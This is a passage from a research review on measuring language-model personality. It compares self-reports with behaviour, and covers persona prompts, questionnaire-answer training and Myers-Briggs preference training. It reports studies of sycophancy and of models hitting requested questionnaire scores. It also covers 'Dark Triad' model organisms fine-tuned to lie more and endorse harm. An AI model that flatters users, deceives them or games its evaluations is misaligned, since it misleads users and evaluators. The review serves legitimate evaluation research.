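On a test with only forward items, the first two respondents would get the same neuroticism score of 4.

If people differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F should have a low V. They did in the human data, where the correlation between F and V ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. The share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, that is (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, in models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, in people. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% between people. Five models gave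 every item the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

Meyer and colleagues also introduce the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which trait and bias favour opposite answers. It is zero if every item is forward-keyed and highest if half the items are reverse-keyed. The same idea applies to behavioural tasks. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker, so the researcher should make option A the risky one half the time.

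Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, response orthogonality almost completely determined how consistent the models appeared. Its correlation with average agreement between items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models scored 0.85 to 0.96 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency that researchers often use to support a test. On balanced tests, agreement between items fell to about zero. A high alpha on an unbalanced test can therefore come entirely from a preference for one end of the scale.

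Larger models had slightly less bias, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The average absolute bias over the personality and risk instruments that allowed the comparison was 0.23 for the ten proprietary models, 0.48 for open-weight models, and 0.09 for the average person.

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's score. If every model were highly agreeable, their trait estimates would barely differ, and even a small bias could account for most of the variation. That does not seem to have happened here, because the models' trait estimates clustered near the middle of the scale.

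Reverse-keyed items do not remove every response style. A model that always chooses the flattering answer will agree that it is kind and disagree that it insults people, just as a kind respondent would. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts variation from this habit as trait variation, so dispositions could account for less than the remaining 10–19%. A balanced questionnaire would show the support company if its assistant had learned to agree with everything, but not if it had learned to choose flattering answers.

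A larger study, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this second habit matters. The researchers tested 244 models from 49 families on Big Five items they had adapted for language models. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Compared with their base models, instruction-tuned versions had shifted towards socially desirable traits. One plausible explanation is that most of the questionnaire measures how favourably a model describes itself. A company that trained for agreeableness might then see conscientiousness rise as well, and mistake a single change in self-description for a broad improvement in character.

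### Self-reports, advice and open-ended replies

Kocielnik and colleagues' tasks are mostly psychology experiments, but other researchers have compared self-reports with what models ordinarily do for users. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues tested 25 models on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements to be about giving advice, such as recommending that people who are upset consider the other person's point of view, and used them to produce 2,262 situational judgment tests. In one test, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking.

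The models rated how much they agreed with the statements and gave advice in the scenarios. For the comparison, the researchers used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model could not just follow an obvious social norm. Every model rated itself below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is not decisive, because a rating of 3 out of 7 and a choice rate of 55% are on different scales, and the choice rate depends on which scenarios the researchers included. The instructions also made models commit to one action when they might otherwise have described both. Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of scales, but self-reports still often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within individual models, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went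 with less support for it in the matching scenarios. Vague questions are unlikely to explain this, because three annotators had confirmed that each scenario tested its statement.

Another possible reason that self-reports predict behavior poorly is that human traits may not describe language models well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers of 25 models formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual standards, with alphas of at least 0.93.

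Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five factors. Across models, self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them cannot explain the low figure. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where people saw consistent differences in how cautious the models were, but the correlation between self-reported and rated caution was −0.14.

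Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with 25 models the uncertainty interval still included zero. Self-reported verbosity correlated at just 0.12 with the number of words models wrote, so it may relate more to unrequested additions than to length.

The study also found a problem with using models as judges. For responsiveness, which means being engaged and adapting to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. If the support company validated its questionnaire only against an AI judge, it could find a respectable correlation that would not hold for customers' impressions. The finding is tentative because it concerns one of five factors and rests on a single uncorrected test.

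### Evidence that scores are valid

Serapio-García and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion for larger, instruction-tuned models. They tested 18 models, varying the prompt around each questionnaire item. Combining 50 short biographies, five introductions and five ways of presenting the answers gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They checked whether scores on the 300-item questionnaire agreed with scores on the BFI.

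Instruction tuning greatly increased the average correlation between the two questionnaires. It was 0.00 for the base model Llama 2 70B and 0.82 for its chat version. For Google's PaLM 62B, it was 0.05 before instruction tuning and 0.87 after. Among tuned models, the correlation also rose with size, from 0.69 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM to 0.90 for the 540-billion-parameter version.

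The researchers tested writing as well as questionnaire answers. They created 2,250 persona prompts that set a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Four models answered the questionnaire and wrote social media posts under these prompts. A separate program then estimated personality from the posts. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

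This is good evidence that the questionnaire detects a persona that also appears in the model's writing. The comparison with people favors the models, however, because correlations tend to be higher when a sample covers a wider range, and the researchers deliberately pushed models to both extremes, where few people would be. The prompt also influenced both the scores and the posts, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the differences in score that remain without it would predict anything.

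*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* offers another kind of support, without using persona prompts. Nine models answered seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on four of the five rounds identified the models in the remaining round with about 84% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier trained only on English answers identified models from their Chinese answers with up to 78% accuracy.

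Models have stable ways of answering, but these need not be traits. The researchers could identify a model with 67–78% accuracy just from which items it left without a valid answer. The share of such items ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. A stable preference for high numbers would also help to identify a model. The researchers call for tests of whether these profiles predict conduct beyond self-report.

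### How far the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we compare what each study varied.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Persona prompts within a model | Scores and personality in posts | Correlation of 0.67 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Prompts and sampling settings within a model | Big Five scores and choices in tasks | Correlation near zero |
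| Contreras | The model | Self-reports and human ratings of replies | Correlation of 0.09 |
| Meyer and colleagues | The model | Forward and reverse items | 81–90% of variation from bias |
| *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* | The model | Repeated rounds of the same tests | 84% of profiles identified |

The last two results are compatible. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is fairly stable, especially within one type of test, so a classifier could recognize a model partly by its bias. The 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found can also be consistent with accurate identification, because small differences add up over many questions. If 3% of the variance in single ratings lies between models and the rest is independent from item to item, the average over the 157 items in the nine-model study would have a reliability of 0.83. Even an easily detected difference may be too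 small, or of the wrong kind, to matter to a customer.

The findings on persona prompts conflict more directly. Serapio-García and colleagues found that these prompts changed a model's trait scores and its writing together, while Kocielnik and colleagues found that they made self-reports more consistent without linking them to choices. The first study's prompts named a trait and its level, while the second's described a whole character. The studies also looked at different behaviour. A social media post gives a model a chance to display a personality, whereas a decision about whether to abandon an answer under pressure does not obviously call for one. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that personas change the surface of a model's text, but object to assuming that its choices will change too. For the support assistant, a higher agreeableness score under a persona prompt might well predict a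 warmer tone, but it would be a much poorer guide to whether the assistant corrects a customer's mistake.

The researchers also disagree about whether self-reports are useful for comparing models. Kocielnik and colleagues report that models with different self-reports also tend to behave differently, and suggest using self-reports to choose a model. Contreras, however, found correlations near zero. Some of this disagreement may arise because Kocielnik and colleagues asked about the specific acts they then measured. Both samples are small, at 11 and 25 models, so a company choosing between models would do better to compare the models' replies to real customer messages.

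Trait scores may correlate weakly with conduct among finished models because the models have similar dispositions, so a weak correlation does not prove that training on the score will fail. This explanation is plausible for a quality that hardly varies between models, but it doesn't fit guardedness, where people saw clear differences in conduct that did not show up in the self-reports. A developer who wanted a less guarded model would have little reason to start by training it to describe itself as less guarded.

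## Raising a score by changing only the answers

The most direct way to raise a trait score is to change how the model answers the test, without showing it examples of the behavior the score should predict. A developer can do this with a persona prompt or by training the model on questionnaire answers. Both methods draw on what the model has already learned about personality tests.

### What models know about the tests

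Questionnaires such as the BFI appear on many websites, often with scoring instructions, so a model's pretraining data may include them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured what 21 models had learned about the BFI, the Short Dark Triad, and two questionnaires on personal values and moral concerns.

The researchers use "item memorization" to mean knowing the statements themselves. To test it, they gave a model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the text. They also removed the most informative word from an item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to restore it. "Evaluation memorization" means knowing which trait an item measures and how many points each answer earns, including on reverse-keyed items. For "target score matching", the researchers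 named a low, middle or high score and asked the model for an answer that would earn it.

| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the recalled item to the real one | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Missing words restored | 39% | 79% | – |
| Matching items to traits (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the BFI |
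| Average error in the points for each answer | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Average distance from the target score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

These results give little evidence that most models have memorized the items. On average, a recalled item was no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been. Matching items to traits doesn't require memorization, because anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell that a statement about being outgoing measures it.

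The researchers expected models to hit target scores by using memorized items and scoring rules, but some models did well without much of either. Qwen3 235B restored only 18% of the missing words and misjudged the points by 1.06 on average, yet it missed its targets by just 0.12. GPT-4o misjudged the points by only 0.10 but missed its targets by 0.77. A general understanding of personality may be enough to produce a chosen score. If so, writing new, secret questions would keep a company's model from reciting known answers, but the model could still recognize what each question measures.

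These results show that models can adjust their answers when asked for a particular score. The researchers leave to later work whether models also do this unasked. The ability matters for training because a model that can already give highly agreeable answers on request only has to learn to give them without being asked. That may be a much smaller change than learning to treat customers differently.

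### An agreeable persona

A persona prompt is a less explicit way of requesting a score. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such prompts change a model's choices as well as its self-reports.

To see how ordinary training changes self-reports, they first compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used logistic regression to estimate how well each trait score predicted whether a model had been instruction-tuned. A score one standard deviation higher on openness multiplied the odds that a model had been tuned by about 4.4 (a coefficient of 1.48), and on agreeableness by about 2.1 (0.74). The same increase in neuroticism cut the odds by about 70% (−1.20). Extraversion and conscientiousness did not significantly change the odds. Tuned models also answered more consistently on every trait except agreeableness.

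The researchers then gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks on risk-taking, implicit bias, honesty and sycophancy, similar to those Kocielnik and colleagues later used. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Pooling the models hid some strong but conflicting relationships. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy among the six smaller models (a coefficient of −10.46) but significantly more among the six larger ones (6.61). For all 12 together, the coefficient was 0.91 and not significant. A company that validated its agreeableness test on a small, cheap model could therefore be wrong even about the direction of the relationship in a larger one.

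For the persona experiment, the researchers replaced neutral system prompts with descriptions such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They again used logistic regression, this time to test whether they could predict the presence of the persona from a model's results. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 3.95, which means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67), which was not statistically significant.

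Dividing one of these coefficients by the other would not give a transfer ratio, because they don't measure gains in points. A persona that raised every self-report by a small but very consistent amount could produce a large coefficient. Across three styles of prompt, the coefficient ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. Not all the sycophancy results were null, so some wordings may have had a slight effect.

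A second persona, described with words such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", gave a similar result. Its effect on self-reported self-regulation was easy to detect (2.2 to 2.9), but it had no significant relation to how many cards a model turned over in the risk-taking task.

### Is sycophancy a fair test of agreeableness?

In the sycophancy task, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues expected an agreeable persona to abandon its first answer to a moral dilemma more often when the user disagreed, because agreeable people tend to seek harmony and approval.

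But agreeableness also includes compassion and straightforwardness, and a compassionate character might keep the answer that seems kinder. The persona prompts included instructions to be supportive, empathetic and cooperative, but no mention of deferring to the user. A persona might therefore make an assistant warmer without making it give in, which a support company would want, but the experiment could not distinguish that outcome from a change in self-description alone. The risk-taking task has a similar weakness, because a disciplined player who wants the most points might turn over more cards or fewer, depending on the odds.

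Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found a link between agreeable personas and sycophancy. They wrote 275 character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open-weight models rate each character's agreeableness. Each model then played every character while responding to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.48. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything regardless of the character it played.

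In all nine models with a positive correlation, however, the average character was less sycophantic than the model with no character. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest correlation, but its average sycophancy score was 0.05 with a character and 0.36 without one, and 99.3% of the characters scored below the model's usual level. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. A program classified the replies by key words and patterns, and a character might have agreed in words the program did not recognize.

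The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Shah and colleagues compared agreeable characters with disagreeable ones, while Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the model's normal behaviour. Instruction-tuned models are already fairly agreeable, so a prompt may have much more room to lower their agreeableness than to raise it. Many of Shah and colleagues' descriptions also nearly specified the conduct, since they covered how the character communicates. Telling a model to play an accommodating mediator gives it a clearer instruction about disagreement than telling it to be compassionate.

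Sycophancy is therefore a reasonable test of one part of agreeableness, the tendency to comply. It doesn't measure whether a persona makes the support company's assistant more patient, and if the company judged success mainly by sycophancy, it would reward behavior it doesn't want.

### Evidence that persona prompts change conduct

Other persona prompts have had large effects outside questionnaires. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used prompts to set each Big Five trait to low, medium or high, then tested the models on standard benchmarks. Each prompt described the trait with many adjectives. The one for low conscientiousness began "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible" and listed seven more.

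That prompt lowered scores on safety benchmarks by 20 to 40 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and two Llama models. It also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so much of the decline could come from the model playing a character who doesn't bother to get answers right. A lower score can also mean a safer model. One of the benchmarks, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a model that gets those questions wrong is less useful to an attacker.

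High extraversion had a more specific effect, lowering accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3, with little change in general knowledge. Fitz and colleagues suggest that extraverts care more about the impression they make and are more willing to deceive for social gain.

The clearest evidence comes from a prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. GPT-4.1 lost 26.4 points and Llama 3 70B lost 22.0 on questions about everyday morality. Their scores on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, fell by less than 3 points, so a general loss of ability cannot explain the larger drop on moral questions.

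This result is also puzzling because the combined prompt asked for low conscientiousness, and asking for that alone had badly damaged general knowledge. If the level of the trait were responsible, both prompts should have caused the damage. The details of the prompt must matter as well, and Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording can cause large swings.

### Why the results differ

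Fitz and colleagues introduced all of their personas with an instruction to respond in a way that matches a description, and *The Personality Illusion* did the same in one of its three prompt styles. That instruction therefore cannot explain why only one of the studies found large effects on conduct.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues' descriptions used three plain adjectives, while Fitz and colleagues' used a long list with "extremely" before each word. The largest effects in Fitz and colleagues' experiments also came from making models worse, whereas an agreeable or disciplined persona is meant to increase something that instruction tuning already encourages. When Fitz and colleagues raised conscientiousness, the gains were much smaller. On questions about moral duties, GPT-4.1 improved by 3.5 points and Llama 3 70B by 6.9, while Llama 4 did slightly worse.

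The adjectives were also more closely related to the tasks. "Careless" and "negligent" bear directly on whether someone answers a question correctly, but "supportive" gives little guidance on whether to change one's mind about a moral dilemma. This fits Kocielnik and colleagues' findings that specific intentions predict behaviour better than broad traits do, and that even detailed personas did not reliably connect self-reports to choices.

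Strength, direction and task varied together, so the existing results don't show which matters most. A researcher could separate them by giving models the moral dilemmas under strong and weak prompts for both high and low agreeableness. If only the prompts for low agreeableness changed how often models switched, the models were most likely already near the upper limit of what a prompt can produce.

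A support company that uses a persona prompt would do better to write down what the assistant should do when a customer is rude or mistaken, and then check how it handles those cases, rather than rely on the questionnaire score.

### Training on questionnaire answers

Training can make a change in the answers permanent. An early example comes from *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022). In an experiment added to a later version of the paper, the researchers collected several models' answers to the BFI and kept 4,318 that indicated high agreeableness and low neuroticism. They had GPT-3.5 write an opposing answer for each and used the pairs to train the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with DPO.

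They then gave the model the Short Dark Triad, which it had not seen in this training. On a scale from 1 to 5, Machiavellianism fell from 3.31 to 2.16, narcissism from 3.36 to 2.52 and psychopathy from 2.69 to 1.93. Before training, the model had agreed that people who mess with it always regret it. Afterwards it disagreed and said that causing harm is never acceptable.

The improvement carried over to new questions, but these were also about the self, so a habit of choosing flattering answers could explain it. Li and colleagues list the lack of other tests as a limitation.

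### Editing answers about the self

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, looked beyond questionnaires to replies in conversation. Their method, PALETTE, changes a model's answers to 12 questions about itself. Most of their experiments use the Myers-Briggs typology, a popular personality system that contrasts traits such as "thinking" and "feeling". One question asks whether the model finds emotional appeals or factual arguments more persuasive, and the edit makes "factual" the more likely continuation of "I usually feel more persuaded by".

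PALETTE borrows a technique that other researchers developed for changing single facts, such as making a model name Marseille as the capital of France. It treats one layer of the model as a matrix W that turns an input vector k into an output vector. Here k represents the word "I" in the context of the question, and v is the output that would lead the model to continue with "factual". The new matrix is

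W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how inputs to the layer normally vary. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited layer produces the desired output for that question. For any other input x, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹x / (kᵀC⁻¹k). This fraction is 1 when x equals k and close to zero when the two have little in common. An edit to the model's answers about itself can therefore affect other text, to the extent that the layer represents the two similarly.

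To test whether the edits changed how the models replied, Hwang and colleagues gave them messages from a collection of emotional conversations, and GPT-4o judged which personality the replies expressed. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the edit for "thinking" raised that trait's rate from 0.365 to 0.620, while a prompt asking for the trait lowered it to 0.305. In Mistral 7B, the edit raised the rate from 0.381 to 0.444, and the prompt raised it to 0.585. Edits to reduce agreeableness lowered its rate from 0.826 to 0.651 in Qwen and from 0.854 to 0.652 in Mistral. Scores on a programming test stayed roughly the same.

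In one conversation, a user reported a good day at work and an evening of television. The original Qwen model congratulated the user warmly, while the version edited for "thinking" called this an "interesting perspective" and asked which shows the user liked. The user's message was not about the model, so the edit had changed more than how the model described itself. But the judges rated only the style of short replies. A support assistant could change its tone in this way and still make the same refund decisions.

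### When training on answers changes choices

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training on questionnaire answers can affect choices. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it. The team fine-tuned seven models on answers to Dark Triad questionnaires. Each example paired a statement for the model to respond to with the answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever scored higher on the trait. The training sets had only 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, and a combined set had about 140.

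After training on Machiavellianism, the models' average score for that trait on the Short Dark Triad rose from 2.73 to 4.22, although this questionnaire shared no items with the training data. The researchers also gave the models moral dilemmas and a game in which they could send another player a true or false message. Training on the combined set had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
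| Endorsed a harmful act that its consequences did not justify | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Endorsed a harmful act that led to a better overall outcome | 49.6% | 71.9% |
| Lies that benefited the model at the other player's expense (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.44 |
| True messages that benefited the other player (out of 3) | 2.41 | 2.31 |

These results suggest that training a model on questionnaire answers can also change its behavior in other tasks. None of the training examples mentioned the dilemmas or the game, so memorizing the 140 answers would not explain why the model's choices changed.

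In the dilemmas, the models endorsed harm more often when it led to a better outcome, by 27.3 points before training and 27.6 points after. Training therefore made them more willing to endorse harm whether or not it led to a better outcome. Either reduced concern about harm or a general tendency to answer yes could explain this. Lulla and colleagues balanced agreement and disagreement in the training answers, which makes a tendency to answer yes less likely. Reversing the questions, so that yes meant refusing to cause harm, would test for it directly.

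The increase in lying is also hard to interpret. A model that chose at random would lie an average of 1.5 times out of three, and the trained models came close to that. They still sent helpful true messages 2.31 times out of three, so they were not choosing at random in general. But the researchers report that the models became worse at following instructions and overfitted to the short answers used in training. All the outcomes were ratings or choices between two options, so they don't show how these models would behave in a long conversation.

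The training also affected traits it did not target. Models trained on narcissism rose by 1.04 points on the narcissism scale, 1.08 on Machiavellianism and 1.20 on psychopathy. The examples seem to have made the models more unpleasant in general, and a developer who tracked only narcissism would have missed most of the change.

Lulla and colleagues pushed models away from the character their developers had given them, as Fitz and colleagues did with their most effective prompts. The support company wants to increase a trait its assistant probably already has. Li and colleagues trained models in that direction, but they measured the result only with another questionnaire. The company could repeat their procedure with statements about agreeableness, then compare the trained and original models in full conversations about refunds. In those conversations, a flattering self-description or a habit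 of answering yes would not be enough to make a model's service look better.

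## Training on examples that display a trait

A developer can also train a model on replies that show a trait in use. The support company, for example, could collect patient answers to rude messages instead of ratings of "I am patient". These examples are more likely than questionnaire answers to change the model's conduct, because they train it directly on the kind of text that customers read. But the model may also learn other features of the replies.

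### Learning from opposed replies

Many of these experiments use the Myers-Briggs typology, which sorts people by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. For *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) built Myers-Briggs training data from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions for assistants. They had ChatGPT pick the preference most relevant to each instruction and write two replies, one for each side. They kept this "behavior" data separate from a second set, in which the model answers questions about its own personality.

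DPO can train on such pairs directly. For each pair, let m be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred reply since training began, minus the increase for the rejected reply. The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−βm)))

where the developer chooses β. At the start m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.05 once m reaches 3. With β = 0.1, m has to reach 30 for the same result, so a small β pushes the model further from where it started.

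Because both replies answer the same instruction, the features they share tend to cancel out, and training strengthens whatever distinguishes them. Ideally, they differ only in the trait. But if ChatGPT wrote longer or more hesitant replies for one side, DPO would reinforce length or hesitancy just as readily.

### Thinking and Feeling in the SPACE study

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained four open-weight models on the 12,159 thinking–feeling pairs from this data. They trained each model once to prefer the Thinking replies, which emphasize logic and consistency, and once to prefer the Feeling replies, which emphasize personal values and other people. Their benchmark, SPACE, first gives the trained models a questionnaire, then tests their basic abilities, and then tests how they interpret situations, make decisions and respond in conversations. The researchers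 did not train on any of these tests, including the questionnaire, or use them to decide when to stop training.

The table gives the percentage of the 46 questions on which each model chose the Feeling answer.

| Model | Original | Feeling training | Feeling prompt | Thinking training | Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0 | 82.6 | 93.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1 | 54.3 | 87.0 | 30.4 | 6.5 |
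| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 56.5 | 95.7 | 41.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 58.7 | – | 39.1 | – |

All the scores moved in the intended direction, but some barely moved. One question is worth 2.2 points, so Thinking training changed the total for Llama 3.1 8B by two answers. A two-sentence prompt moved the scores much further than training did. The researchers trained with β = 1 and stopped early, which may partly explain the small shifts.

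Basic abilities changed little. On tests of school science, reading comprehension and arithmetic, 22 of the 24 changes in accuracy after training were smaller than 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was a fall of 2.25 points. However, the arithmetic scores for Llama 3.2 3B depended on how replies were graded. Both trained versions scored about 78% when the researchers accepted a correct number anywhere in the reply. In a later comparison that checked only the last number, the Thinking version scored 35.0% and the Feeling version 13.1%. The two may be equally good at arithmetic but end their replies differently, which would matter to a customer looking for the final price.

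### Changes in interpretation and decisions

Training had much larger effects on some of the other tasks, especially in the Llama models. In one, the model reads a question and an indirect reply, and decides whether the reply means yes, no or "it depends", or is unclear. In another, it chooses between two gambling machines after seeing one past result from the first and three from the second. In the conversation tasks, it responds to a film recommendation or a travel proposal. The table compares the smallest Llama model with Qwen2.5 7B, which showed the weakest effects.

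| Response (% of cases) | Llama 3.2 3B: original | Thinking | Feeling | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged an indirect reply unclear | 23.9 | 2.7 | 72.4 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 67.1 |
| Chose the little-observed machine | 74.3 | 84.2 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 37.5 | 30.6 |
| Asked for more information about a film | 21.0 | 5.9 | 74.8 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Accepted a travel proposal | 29.4 | 39.0 | 18.8 | 27.3 | 28.4 | 26.2 |

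These changes affected the models' task performance. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the indirect replies rose from 58.5% to 70.5% with Thinking training and fell to 23.6% with Feeling training. Accuracy moved in the same directions in the other three models.

After correction for multiple tests, the Thinking and Feeling versions differed significantly in their choice of machine in all four models, in requests for film information in three, and in accepting travel proposals in only one, Llama 3.2 3B. Each version comes from a single training run, so the tests do not estimate how much a second run would differ.

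Training changed these choices as well as questionnaire answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, it changed the questionnaire score less than prompting did but changed the choices more. The Feeling prompt raised the score by 30.5 points and cut requests for film information by 15 points, whereas Feeling training raised the score by 19.6 points and increased requests by 54 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, the prompts had larger effects than training on both requests and the questionnaire score.

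### Prompts that oppose the training

Liu and colleagues then prompted the trained models for the opposite preference. If training had taught a model only to play a role by default, telling it to play the opposite role might cancel the effect.

As measured by the questionnaire, the Thinking prompt almost completely removed the effect of training on the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B. With the prompt, this version gave Feeling answers to 10.9% of the questions, down from 82.6%. The original model answered 8.7% that way under the same prompt, a difference of one question.

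The Feeling version's choice of machines did not change as fully. With the prompt, it chose the little-observed machine 66.3% of the time, up from 31.3%, but the original model with the same prompt chose it 78.6% of the time. The gap between the two models shrank from 43.0 points without the prompt to 12.3 with it, so about 29% of the training effect remained. A developer who used the questionnaire to check whether a prompt had undone unwanted training would have missed this remaining effect.

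On other tasks, hardly any of the training's effect remained under the Thinking prompt. For example, Feeling training raised the rate at which Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier lottery from 54.5% to 69.7%, but under the Thinking prompt the trained model chose it 24.4% of the time, compared with about 23% for the original model.

Across 138 comparisons, Liu and colleagues classify 73.9% of the training effects as retained under an opposing prompt. This overstates how much survived. An effect counts as retained if the trained model with the prompt differs from the original model without it in the same direction as after training alone, however small the difference. Cases with no change also count. For example, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B always chose the earlier of two payments, whatever their training or prompt, which added four retained effects. In the published results, 26 of the 102 retained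 cases showed no change from training alone or from training and the prompt combined. Excluding these cases lowers the figure to 68%.

### Did the trait cause the changes?

The remaining gap in machine choices shows that training left a lasting change, but it doesn't identify that change as a preference for Feeling. The strongest reason for doubt comes from the other three Myers-Briggs dimensions, which Liu and colleagues tested on three of the models. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

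| Training | Judged indirect replies unclear (%) | Asked for more information about a film (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking / Feeling | 2.7 / 72.4 | 5.9 / 74.8 |
| Extraversion / Introversion | 5.6 / 78.5 | 17.6 / 89.9 |
| Sensing / Intuition | 2.3 / 53.5 | 1.7 / 95.0 |
| Judging / Perceiving | 21.9 / 41.2 | 5.0 / 100.0 |

In all three models, training for introversion, intuition or perceiving had the same two effects as training for Feeling. A request for more information could express Feeling if it shows interest in the other person, or perceiving if it keeps options open, but it is harder to see why introversion should have the same effect. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT wrote more tentative replies for these four preferences than for their opposites, and the models learned to be tentative. Researchers could test this by counting questions and hedges in the training pairs, then retraining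 on pairs that match in both.

A bias towards answering B could also explain the gambling results. On the lotteries, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose option B 91.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the original and 38.3% for the Thinking version. In all four models, Feeling training increased the choice of B and Thinking training reduced it. In the machine task, as the researchers describe it, machine A has one past result and machine B has three, so a model that had merely come to favour B would choose the little-observed machine less often. Meyer and colleagues warned about this kind of response bias in tests of risk-taking. It could also account for some of the gap that remained under the Thinking prompt. Swapping the machines' labels would show how much of the effect it explains.

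The prompts provide some evidence for the trait, because they don't involve the training pairs and a quirk of those pairs therefore cannot explain their effects. In all four original models, the Feeling prompt led to more "unclear" judgements than the Thinking prompt and fewer choices of the little-observed machine, just as training did. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the share of "unclear" judgements was 5.8% with the Feeling prompt and 3.3% with the Thinking prompt, a far smaller difference than after training (72.4% and 2.7%). For film information, the same model asked slightly less often with the Feeling prompt than with the Thinking prompt, the reverse of the training result. Training probably moved some choices in a direction the models already associate with these labels, while the data added a large general effect of its own, at least in this model.

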